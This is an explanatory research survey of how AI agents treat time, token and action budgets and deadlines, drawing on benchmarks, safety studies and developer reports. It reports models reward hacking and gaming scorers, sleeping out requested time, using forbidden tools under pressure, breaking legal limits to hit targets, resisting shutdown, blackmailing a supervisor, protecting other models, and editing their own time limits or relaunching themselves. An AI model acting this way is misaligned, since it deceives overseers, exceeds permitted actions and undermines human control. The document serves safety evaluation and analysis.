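In the study, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about disconnection. The drop from 60 to 47 percent in its answers about being unplugged is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning uncovered a settled wish to survive.

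### Cheating at different effort levels

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested how often models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, a form of reward hacking, in eight settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could invent a summary that would pass an automatic check.

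All six models in the comparison hacked more often at high effort than at low effort. The difference was largest for OpenAI's models, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced hacking. The two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

Both Claude models hacked at least as often with reasoning turned off as at any other reasoning level. This would fit a possibility Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered, that a model might cheat on impulse but decide against it when given time to think. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a clearer effect. In four pairs of models, the version with this training hacked between 32 and 170 percent more often than the version without it.

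Other work mostly shows more cheating or shortcuts as reasoning effort rises. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts with each increase in effort from low to high. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined the internal activations of models trained partly on examples of reward hacking. Llama and Falcon models showed stronger internal signs of hacking when they wrote out their reasoning, but the effect was weaker or opposite in Qwen models.

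Sun and colleagues found the largest difference. In their programming tasks, the project's stored history could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to find the answer online in 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra-high effort. With these changes, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 percent to 59.1 percent.

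It's debatable whether this is misconduct, since a good programmer might also look through a project's history, but it shows that more effort can change what an agent does as well as how long it works. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it should have preserved. Its run at lower effort passed. The researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting, so a single case like this could be chance.

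A further complication is that newer models may recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade or reward them. Forkast, a news site, reported that the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high effort. If models recognize tests more often when they think longer, comparisons across effort levels could make high effort look safer than it is.

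### What shorter thinking takes away

Less thinking makes models less capable on hard problems. As the number of variables in Hu and colleagues' puzzles grew, models that had to answer directly soon did little better than guessing, while reasoning models stayed almost perfect. A model that cheats less at low effort might therefore only be less able to cheat.

That can't fully explain the results from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who deliberately included exploits that take little skill. For example, recording an invalid sale is no harder than recording a valid one. But a model still has to notice that the invalid sale would fill its quota, and it may be less likely to notice with less thinking. Testers could separate this from a difference in willingness by pointing out the opportunity at every effort level and checking whether the gap remains.

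Most of these tests also concern cheating on the task at hand, which a model might do even if it cared about nothing beyond that task. Another of the eight settings, in which an email assistant can hide a colleague's suggestion to replace the assistant, comes closest to testing long-horizon instrumental behavior. None of the tests measured whether a model with less thinking gathers fewer resources for later.

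An agent that thinks less at each step may take more steps, so switching off its reasoning may not limit what it does. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on command-line tasks that it solved at every setting. It averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

Models can also reason without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. Cutting a model's thinking tokens can make it harder for the model to find elaborate plans and, in some models, can make cheating less common. But a model this capable could still see the simplest reasons to keep running or gain resources.

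## Tests of agents told how much time or budget they have

A stated limit can restrain an agent only if the agent can track how much of it is left and acts on that information. Suppose the laundry robot's owner asks it to fold for ten minutes and it is still folding at minute twenty. It may have lost track of the time, or it may have noticed the time and carried on. A visible clock would help only if the robot had lost track.

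### How a language model can tell the time

Language models have no internal clock, so they can work out how much time has passed only from the text they are given. The software running a model may provide a clock it can call, or add the remaining time or tokens to each message. Otherwise, the model has to rely on clues such as the times in file listings and the run times in test output. If a file from the start of a job was last changed at 21:41 and a recent one at 22:05, the job has been running for about 24 minutes.

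*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how much agents depend on timestamps and other time clues by asking three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the full record, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were off by about 2.6. An agent off by a factor of 2.6 could estimate ten minutes for a task that had taken about four minutes, or 26.

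Ma and colleagues point out in *Timely Machine* that token counts are a poor guide to time when an agent has to wait for its tools. They also tested existing models on science questions, giving each model a timer and three-quarters of its usual time. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on only 8 percent of the questions and finished 48 percent of all the questions on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every question but finished only 43 percent on time.

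### Working for as long as requested

AgentTime, from October 2026, is the largest test of whether agents can keep to a requested time. It contains 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, web research, slide editing and training small models. The researchers ended each prompt by telling the agent "Please work on this task for a full" five minutes, or some other period, and to use that time to complete the task as well as it could.

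Each agent attempted each task three times, starting from scratch each time. The requested run time typically rose fourfold between attempts, for example from 1.25 minutes to 5 and then 20, and the longest was 60 hours. The agents could check the time, and they could run past the requested time until a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest request. The researchers counted a run as on time if its length was within 5 percent of the requested time.

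| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. On the shortest requests, it ran over in 79 percent of cases, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. On the longest, it stopped early in 89 percent of cases, typically after less than a third of the requested time. The requested time made much more difference on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

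Fable ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other two agents ran in OpenAI's Codex. To check whether the software explained the difference between the agents, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks. Most of the difference came from the models.

The instruction asks for an exact duration, which is stricter than a deadline because finishing early also violates it. If only late runs count as failures, the three agents' results are much closer, and Fable does better than Sol. Astra's late runs were mostly small overruns, typically about 15 percent, on the shortest requests. An agent that aims to finish at an exact time will also run late more often than one that only has to finish by then, so these figures probably overstate how often the agents would miss an ordinary deadline.

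A model can't check the time during a long stretch of thinking. In one of the swapped runs, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question and thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then tried to keep to the 75 seconds, apparently counting from that first check, and answered after 15 minutes.

### Waiting out the clock

An agent can finish on time without making good use of the time it was given. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs with transcripts clear enough to classify. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waits. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work.

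The waiting was concentrated in longer jobs. Excluding the exam questions, 49 of Astra's runs ended on time, including all 14 in which it slept. Near the end of the others, it was rechecking its work in 24 and still changing the result or running a job it needed in only 11. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 such runs, and Fable was still working in all 4 of its runs. These samples are small and come mostly from a few benchmarks.

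Sleeping until the time is up is a mild form of budget gaming, since the run lasts as long as the user asked but the extra time produces nothing. The user may have asked for more time than the task could use, in which case the agent could say it has finished and offer to stop. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest testing whether agents that finish early tell the user or wait.

Extra time often did not improve the agents' scores. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher for only 23 to 25 percent. Astra's results are the best evidence of this, because it ran about 12 times longer and still improved on only 23 percent of tasks. Fable's results are weaker evidence, since it barely used the additional time. On tasks where more work did help, stopping early could greatly lower the score. On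 one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100 percent when asked for an hour. The agents made only one run for each request, so some of these differences are due to chance.

### Turn limits and clock deadlines

An agent that works well within a limit in one unit, such as messages, can do badly when the limit is in another, such as minutes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and vacation. Two copies of a chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time when limited to a total of five to nine messages. When they had a deadline of four to six minutes and were told of it only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4 percent.

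The agents had no clock, but they had the information to estimate the time. According to their instructions, each message used as much time as it would take to speak at 150 words per minute. The average message was 93 words, or about 37 seconds. Five such messages take just over three minutes, and pairs limited to five messages almost always reached a deal.

When each message also showed the seconds remaining, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose to 32 percent. The offers were about as generous as before, but the odds of an agent accepting one were more than six times higher, with payoff and deadline held constant.

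In later tests, the researchers repeated the total time limit at every turn without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1 improved from 2 to 7 percent, compared with 23 percent when it could see the time remaining. GPT-4.1 also improved slightly, from 40 to 47 percent, while GPT-5-mini did no better than before. Telling GPT-5.1 that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, without giving any numbers, worked better than the exact countdown. Many agents that saw the countdown still didn't act on it by settling.

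Telling the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each move had mixed effects. GPT-5.1's score rose from 2 to 36 percent, so it could apparently track time usefully but hadn't done so unprompted. GPT-4.1 improved less than it did with a countdown, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. These models are older than the ones in AgentTime. Some others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed so few deals under any condition that their results are weak evidence about timekeeping.

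### One budget for six problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a budget among several problems. Each model received sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for the whole set. The budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the same model had used on average without a limit. In half the tests, the model could only write, and its budget was in tokens. In the other half, it could run code, and it had a budget of actions and could see how many were left.

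The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and calculated which division of the budget would have solved the most problems. That division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In the tests without tools, it solved an average of 1.16 more problems out of six. Part of this gap is luck, because the researchers calculated the best division from the results of five attempts at each level, which the model didn't have during the test.

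The effect of a problem's place in the set is harder to explain as luck. Although the order was random, models without tools always did worse on the sixth problem than on the first. With the tighter budget, the first problem took up 21 to 53 percent of the output that the researchers could attribute to a specific problem, compared with 17 percent if it had been divided equally.

With tools and the looser budget, many agents gave up too early. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that an agent missed but that the best division of its budget would have included. For four of the six models, the most common cause was that the agent opened a problem it could solve on its own, made partial progress and left without submitting an answer. This accounted for 67 percent of these misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 55 percent for GPT-5.5, and 38 percent each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. With the tighter budget,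 four models most often missed such problems because they had spent their actions on others.

In one experiment, the software made agents look at every problem before they could take a second action on any of them. This rule raised the programming scores of all three models tested, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, but it lowered some scores in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Wang and colleagues think the rule works best in programming because a failed test quickly shows which problems need more effort.

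### Estimating what is still needed

An agent deciding whether to continue also needs to estimate how much more the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each unfinished run to the same model, one step at a time, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

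On every kind of task, every model underestimated what remained more often than it overestimated it. On runs that would fail, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Although these warnings came late, ending each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some warnings were false alarms. The agents had part of the information they needed to stop but didn't use it until asked.

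In AgentTime, by contrast, agents tended to overestimate. Before starting a task, each of the three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times without a time request were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which mostly concerns tokens, actions or goods once a task is under way, whereas AgentTime's forecasts were of minutes and were made before the task began. Astra kept to requested times within a factor of 1.18 even though its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, so an agent can keep to a time limit without knowing how long the task needs.

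### Searching after the results are useless

Some agents keep going after recognizing that continuing isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions and a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned an unrelated paragraph. After each result, they asked the agent whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. They fixed their main predictions before the test runs and later repeated the central tests on 300 new questions, with the same outcome.

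When the search was broken, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered no more than 7 percent of the questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they had used all eight of their actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the software made it answer from memory after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

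At first the agents didn't know they had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search wasn't clearly a mistake. The researchers then told them both facts and showed them a running count of actions. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered more often, but mostly with their last action. When given sixteen actions instead of eight, they waited until the sixteenth to answer, made about twice as many searches and got no more answers right.

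To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answers, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Δ is positive when an agent stops because useless results are accumulating, and zero when it stops at a fixed step or only at the deadline. For Qwen3-8B, Δ was −0.06 without help and −0.20 when the agent could see its budget. It became clearly positive, at 0.33, only when the software removed the search option after five useless results. That rule also kept the agent's typical stopping point the same when the budget doubled.

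Writing the same rule into the instructions worked much less well. Two of the four open models followed it in part, and the other two answered early regardless of their assessment of the results. The researchers also told the models that they would get 1 point for a correct answer and lose 0.05 for each search, so searching with a broken tool could only lose points. The small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence.

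Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without prompting, it was somewhat more likely to stop after a longer run of failures, but it still used up its budget on 45 percent of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. The researchers simulated the failures. Real search tools may recover later or return partly useful results, so a rule of five could make an agent give up too soon.

### Unable to keep time or unwilling to stop

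Testers can rule out ignorance of the limit as a cause of failure by showing the agent exactly how much time or budget is left. In the negotiations, doing this raised the share that ended in a deal, but about two-thirds still ended without one. The agents in R³-Bench that could run code always had access to their remaining balance, so losing track of it can't explain why they abandoned problems they could solve.

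An agent that knows how much time or budget is left may still misjudge what the task needs, fail to act on what it knows, or prefer to continue. Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating these possibilities, because they recorded each agent's judgments separately from its actions. They also asked three small models to estimate their chances. By its own estimates, Llama-3.1-8B should have answered immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32. When the researchers replayed these runs with answering as the only option, the models complied 89 to 98 percent of the time. That looks more like a habit of making one more search than a wish to keep running.

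The early stops in AgentTime are also unlikely to be mainly errors about time. Fable sometimes answered an exam question within half a minute when asked to spend twenty minutes, a gap far larger than its usual error in estimating how long finished runs took. It may have had nothing left to do. Astra's sleeping shows that it can keep time and will follow a request to continue, but doesn't show whether it would stop if its goals favored continuing.

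An agent with too little time has to choose between finishing the task and respecting the limit, so the shortest requests come nearest to testing which the agent puts first. Sol ran late on 91 percent of them. However, an agent that runs late may have chosen to finish its work or may not have checked the clock, and the running time alone can't show which. A tester could find out by interrupting the agent to tell it that the requested time has run out, then seeing whether it stops.

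## Tests of safe conduct on short tasks and under tight deadlines

An agent that finishes on time may have broken a rule to do so. A deadline in its goal removes the reason to pursue plans whose benefits would come later, but it can also make a forbidden shortcut more useful. Researchers have tested agents with simulated deadlines, impossible tasks and announced shutdowns, though they have rarely separated the effect of limited time from other sources of difficulty.

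### When a shortcut is worth most

Suppose the laundry robot has to fold ten shirts, at one minute each, from a dryer that stays locked for six minutes while it cools. Forcing the lock risks a fire, so the robot's owner has forbidden it. With twenty minutes, the robot can wait, fold all ten shirts and still finish early, so it gains nothing by forcing the lock. With ten minutes, it can fold only four shirts if it waits, but all ten if it forces the lock.

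For a deadline of t minutes, the number of extra shirts it gets by forcing the lock is

min(t, 10) − min(max(t − 6, 0), 10)

where the first term is what it folds after forcing the lock and the second is what it folds after waiting. The gain is zero for any deadline of sixteen minutes or more. It rises to six shirts at ten minutes, stays there down to six minutes, and then falls toward zero because there is too little time to fold much either way. If the robot considers forcing the lock as bad as losing five shirts, it will do so for any deadline between five and eleven minutes.

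A designer who shortens the deadline to rule out hour-long projects, such as building a second robot, could therefore give the robot a reason to force the lock. But if the dryer is broken, more time doesn't weaken that reason. Because the dryer will never unlock, forcing it is worth all ten shirts even when the robot has a whole day to work.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests whether pressure leads agents to use a tool that their instructions forbid. It combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. Its instructions say that either would complete the task and describe the harm the forbidden one would cause. For example, an agent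 assigned to a security audit can complete it properly or just clear the warnings. The tools are simulated, so using them causes no harm.

The agent first has up to twelve turns without pressure. It then receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages from senders ranging from automated systems to board members, with up to twelve turns after each message. Time pressure combines an approaching deadline with warnings about delay and demands for more frequent progress reports. Other kinds of pressure involve money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is watching closely. A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or completes every stage without using it.

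The table shows how often six of the twelve models used the forbidden tool, along with the average for all twelve.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end, all kinds of pressure | By the end, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
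| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

The average for time pressure is in the middle of the range, which runs from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for money. But these figures don't isolate the effect of a deadline, because the researchers included the same approaching deadline in all six kinds of pressure. At most, the figures show how much the other features of time pressure, such as warnings about delay, add to the deadline's effect.

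Every correct call to the safe tool also returned an error, and the researchers told the agent that its request wasn't at fault. As with the broken dryer, the agent could complete the task only by breaking the rule, no matter how much time it had. Giving up was safe, but it triggered the next, more insistent message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages.

The agents also had more opportunities to use the forbidden tool once the pressure began. The first column of the table covers up to 12 turns, while the others cover up to 156. An agent with a fixed 18.6 percent chance of using the tool at each of the thirteen stages would use it at least once in 93 percent of runs, even if the messages had no effect. The actual chance varies by scenario, but longer runs could explain some of the increase.

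The timing of the violations suggests that tight deadlines caused few of them. On average, 35 percent of a model's violations came before any message, and another 23 percent came after the first message, when the deadline was still more than six months away. Less than 4 percent came after the last two messages, when the deadline was under an hour away. This low figure doesn't show that tight deadlines are harmless, because only agents that had resisted every earlier message reached them.

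The messages probably had some effect, since more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after one. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool after noting that it had 96 hours left and only a 9 percent risk of detection. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time, so they were aware of the rule. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

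### Urgency and impossible requests

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use the term "agentic pressure" for the conflict an agent faces when it can't both finish its task and follow the rules. The agent may be short of time, steps or money. Broken tools, missing information or rigid rules may obstruct it. People can add to the pressure by stressing urgency, pleading, or offering an unauthorized option.

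Jiang and Tang adapted existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and software tools, and added a medical scenario. In one travel task, the agent has to get someone to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the trains repeatedly, the agent decides to book a flight as an exception. When the request doesn't stress urgency, the agent explains that no permitted route exists and declines. Unlike PropensityBench, this comparison keeps the task blocked and changes only the urgency. However, Jiang and Tang present it as an example and don't report how often the agent behaves this way.

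Across all the tests, the researchers measured the share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71.1 to 54.5 percent for GPT-4o and from 69.2 to 46.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 percent, which supports their view that agents give up safety to achieve their goals. But Gemini's success rate fell from 66.3 to 58.5 percent, and only two of the five models became more successful. The success rate also includes justified refusals of impossible tasks.

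Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse by helping agents construct excuses. Tests at different effort levels also mostly found more misconduct with more thinking. However, Jiang and Tang's evidence comes from just five models, and one of the five, GPT-4o, also rated the excuses.

Repeating the rules prominently didn't help GPT-4o, and neither did asking it to review its plan for violations. Jiang and Tang had more success with "pressure isolation", which keeps urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the system that plans. Under high pressure, it raised the share of rules followed from 46.8 to 55.8 percent for Gemini, but only from 54.5 to 56.1 percent for GPT-4o. The planner still needs the deadline, so a designer using this method would have to pass it on without the alarming language.

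### Longer runs

Giving an agent a longer task doesn't necessarily make it more careful. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang lengthened travel-planning tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, with no feedback along the way. The agents broke more rules, especially explicit requirements such as the user's budget. Adding random tool errors had a similar effect.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested agents over thirty rounds of managing investments or setting wages. The agents remembered earlier rounds. In some runs, their performance target became more demanding every ten rounds, while in matching control runs it stayed the same. In the control runs, none of the eight models broke the rules in any of the thirty rounds.

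Violations rose sharply when the targets became harder. In the investment task, every model stayed within the legal limit on risky holdings for the first ten rounds. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate was 87.5 percent over the next ten. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in 47 to 100 percent of the last ten rounds, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did.

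These agents had a performance target, not a deadline, but the control runs show that long runs don't necessarily lead to violations on their own. The results may differ from those of the travel test because the agents had less to remember. An agent setting wages has one numerical limit to check in each round, while an agent in the travel test has to keep track of many requirements over dozens of steps. Jiang and Tang think that smaller models break rules mainly because they forget them. If so, shorter tasks or regular reminders could reduce violations, but they wouldn't help when an agent can reach its target only by breaking a rule.

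In separate one-off tests, Ling and colleagues found that all eight models refused when a user directly asked them to exceed the investment limit. But when given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90 percent of the time. Testing only whether an agent refuses improper requests would miss shortcuts that it takes to reach its target.

### Resisting shutdown before the work is done

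Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirteen models a short series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. The proofs about patience and shutdown imply that even an agent that cares only about a short task can have a reason to avoid being shut down.

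The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, to finish the problems, or because they were unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When Palisade told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced the figure to 2 percent.

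*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test that Google DeepMind researchers ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting any action other than immediately accepting the shutdown as a failure. Gemini met this standard in 7 percent of runs with no advance instruction and in 84 percent when told to allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the math problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with one model, also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance.

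The researchers then moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, even without the clarified instructions. Their reason to keep running may have ended with the task, or they may simply have been following instructions, which no longer conflicted. The result therefore doesn't show that their goals ended with the task.

In online discussion of these results, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the instrumental reasoning people worry about, and that clear instructions merely outweigh it for now. A defender replied that a goal set for one session, which the user can override, is much easier to control than one that carries over between sessions. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks.

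Other tests are harder to explain this way. In an Anthropic experiment with fictional emails, Claude threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he canceled a shutdown planned for 5 p.m. Most of the models tested still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic thinks the cause may be a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario.

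Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which doing the assigned work faithfully would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven models tested sometimes acted to protect the other model. A drive to complete the task would have led them to allow the shutdown, so a model may still have reasons to prevent a shutdown after its task is finished.

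Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the Palisade experiment, which used one kind of task with no serious harm at stake. Models may also have treated the shutdown as a puzzle. The DeepMind researchers examined the runs in which Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but didn't comply at once. In 89 percent of them, its written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

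### Separating the deadline from the blocked task

A cleaner experiment would independently vary the length of the task, the time left and whether a safe route exists. The table shows what researchers could learn by varying the last two. They would run each combination in the table with both short and long tasks.

| Safe route | Time left | What a violation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Enough to use it | The agent breaks the rule even when it doesn't need to |
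| Works | Too little to use it | The deadline makes the shortcut attractive |
| Fails | Plenty | The blocked task is enough |
| Fails | Very little | Either cause, or both together |

Researchers could adapt PropensityBench for this by repairing the safe tool in half of the runs. Agents must already look up several pieces of information before they can use it, so adding more lookups would lengthen the task without changing the temptation. Researchers would also need to compare agents over the same number of turns. They could replace the pressure messages with the neutral messages already in the scenarios to see how much misconduct comes merely from asking an agent to try again.

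To reveal long-range plans, these tests would also have to offer the agent something useful only after the deadline. PropensityBench comes close in its self-proliferation scenarios, where agents used the forbidden tool 52.8 percent of the time. But that tool also completed the current task, which may be the only reason agents used it. A better test would give the agent ten minutes and offer it both a forbidden shortcut for the current task and access to a computer that it could use only next week. An agent whose goal ends in ten minutes might take the shortcut, but it would have no reason to spend any time getting the computer.

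## Reports from AI systems in use

Developers sometimes learn by accident how an agent treats a limit, when an experiment runs too long or an agent returns half-finished work and someone investigates. These reports cover real work, but developers write about the runs that surprised them and seldom count the rest. The reports are therefore much better evidence that a behavior can occur than of how common it is.

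### A time limit inside the experiment

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system it had built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system used language models to propose machine learning experiments, code and run them, and write papers about the results. Each experiment had a two-hour limit. The developers' report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), describes cases where an experiment ran over its limit and the system tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behavior, reproduces an edit that raised the limit from two hours to four.

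In one run, the system added a command that relaunched its own program, and the program kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its work after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In response, the researchers recommended strict sandboxing, with limits on storage and internet access.

The edit may have been a routine change to the code rather than an attempt by the AI to get more computing. A reader who went through the released code concluded that the limit in the published example was probably part of the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit. The released instructions didn't tell it to leave the limit alone. Junior programmers sometimes do much the same when they lengthen a time limit to make a failing test pass. The story has also become more dramatic over time. Dharna and colleagues describe a controlled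 sandbox, while the 2024 report acknowledges that the system had very little sandboxing.

On either reading, the system's task was to finish the experiment, and the cutoff was an obstacle. A system whose objective gave no credit for results after two hours would have gained nothing from the edit. The researchers don't say how many of these edits the system made. In two of its three research areas, it generated 412 ideas and completed experiments for 209 of them, so the edits could have occurred in a small fraction of its runs.

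In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported on a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a graphics processor and was scored partly on how fast the program ran. The model's program looked up an answer that the scoring software had already computed, and it turned off a step that the software needed to time the program correctly. METR found cheating of some kind, not necessarily involving timing, in about 30 percent of o3's runs on the set of research tasks that included this one.

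A penalty for running time works only if the agent can't change the measurement. If the laundry robot's objective is to fold as many shirts as possible before a kitchen timer rings, it can fold more by winding the timer back, whereas a robot whose objective ends after ten actual minutes gains nothing by doing so. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the clock out of the agent's reach. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the timer outside the agent's workspace, and the agent could neither see nor change the recorded time.

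### Hurrying as the context window fills

A context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a language model can process at once. When an agent's window is full, either the run ends or the software must remove or summarize earlier text. The window therefore acts as an external cutoff. If the software shows the model how much room is left, the window is also a stated limit.

Cognition, the company behind the software agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model summarized its progress and became more decisive as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Developers call this hurrying "context anxiety", though the name doesn't imply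 that the model feels anything.

Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the model from hurrying, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It also switched on a version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but capped use at 200,000, which worked well. After using 180,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window has 10 percent left and may start to hurry. With a 1-million-token window, it seems to have 82 percent left and carries on normally, although the software will still stop it at 200,000.

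This report is better evidence about causes than most reports from use. The actual cutoff stayed the same while the apparent one moved, so the hurrying probably came from the model's estimate of its window rather than the amount of text in it. But Cognition published no counts, and the larger window may have differed from the ordinary one in other ways.

The trick also keeps the model from preparing for the real cutoff. If someone tells the laundry robot it has fifty minutes and then cuts the power after ten, the robot folds without rushing but may leave the basket at the top of the stairs. Developers who use the trick therefore need software that saves the work before the cutoff.

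Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes for itself unprompted, and did so more near the end of its context window. A model that leaves notes for later is working on a task that continues after its window is full. Users usually want this, but it means that the window's limit doesn't give the model's goal an end date. The model sometimes paraphrased its task in the notes and left out important details, and Devin did worse when Cognition relied on them instead of Cognition's own memory system. Occasionally the model used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

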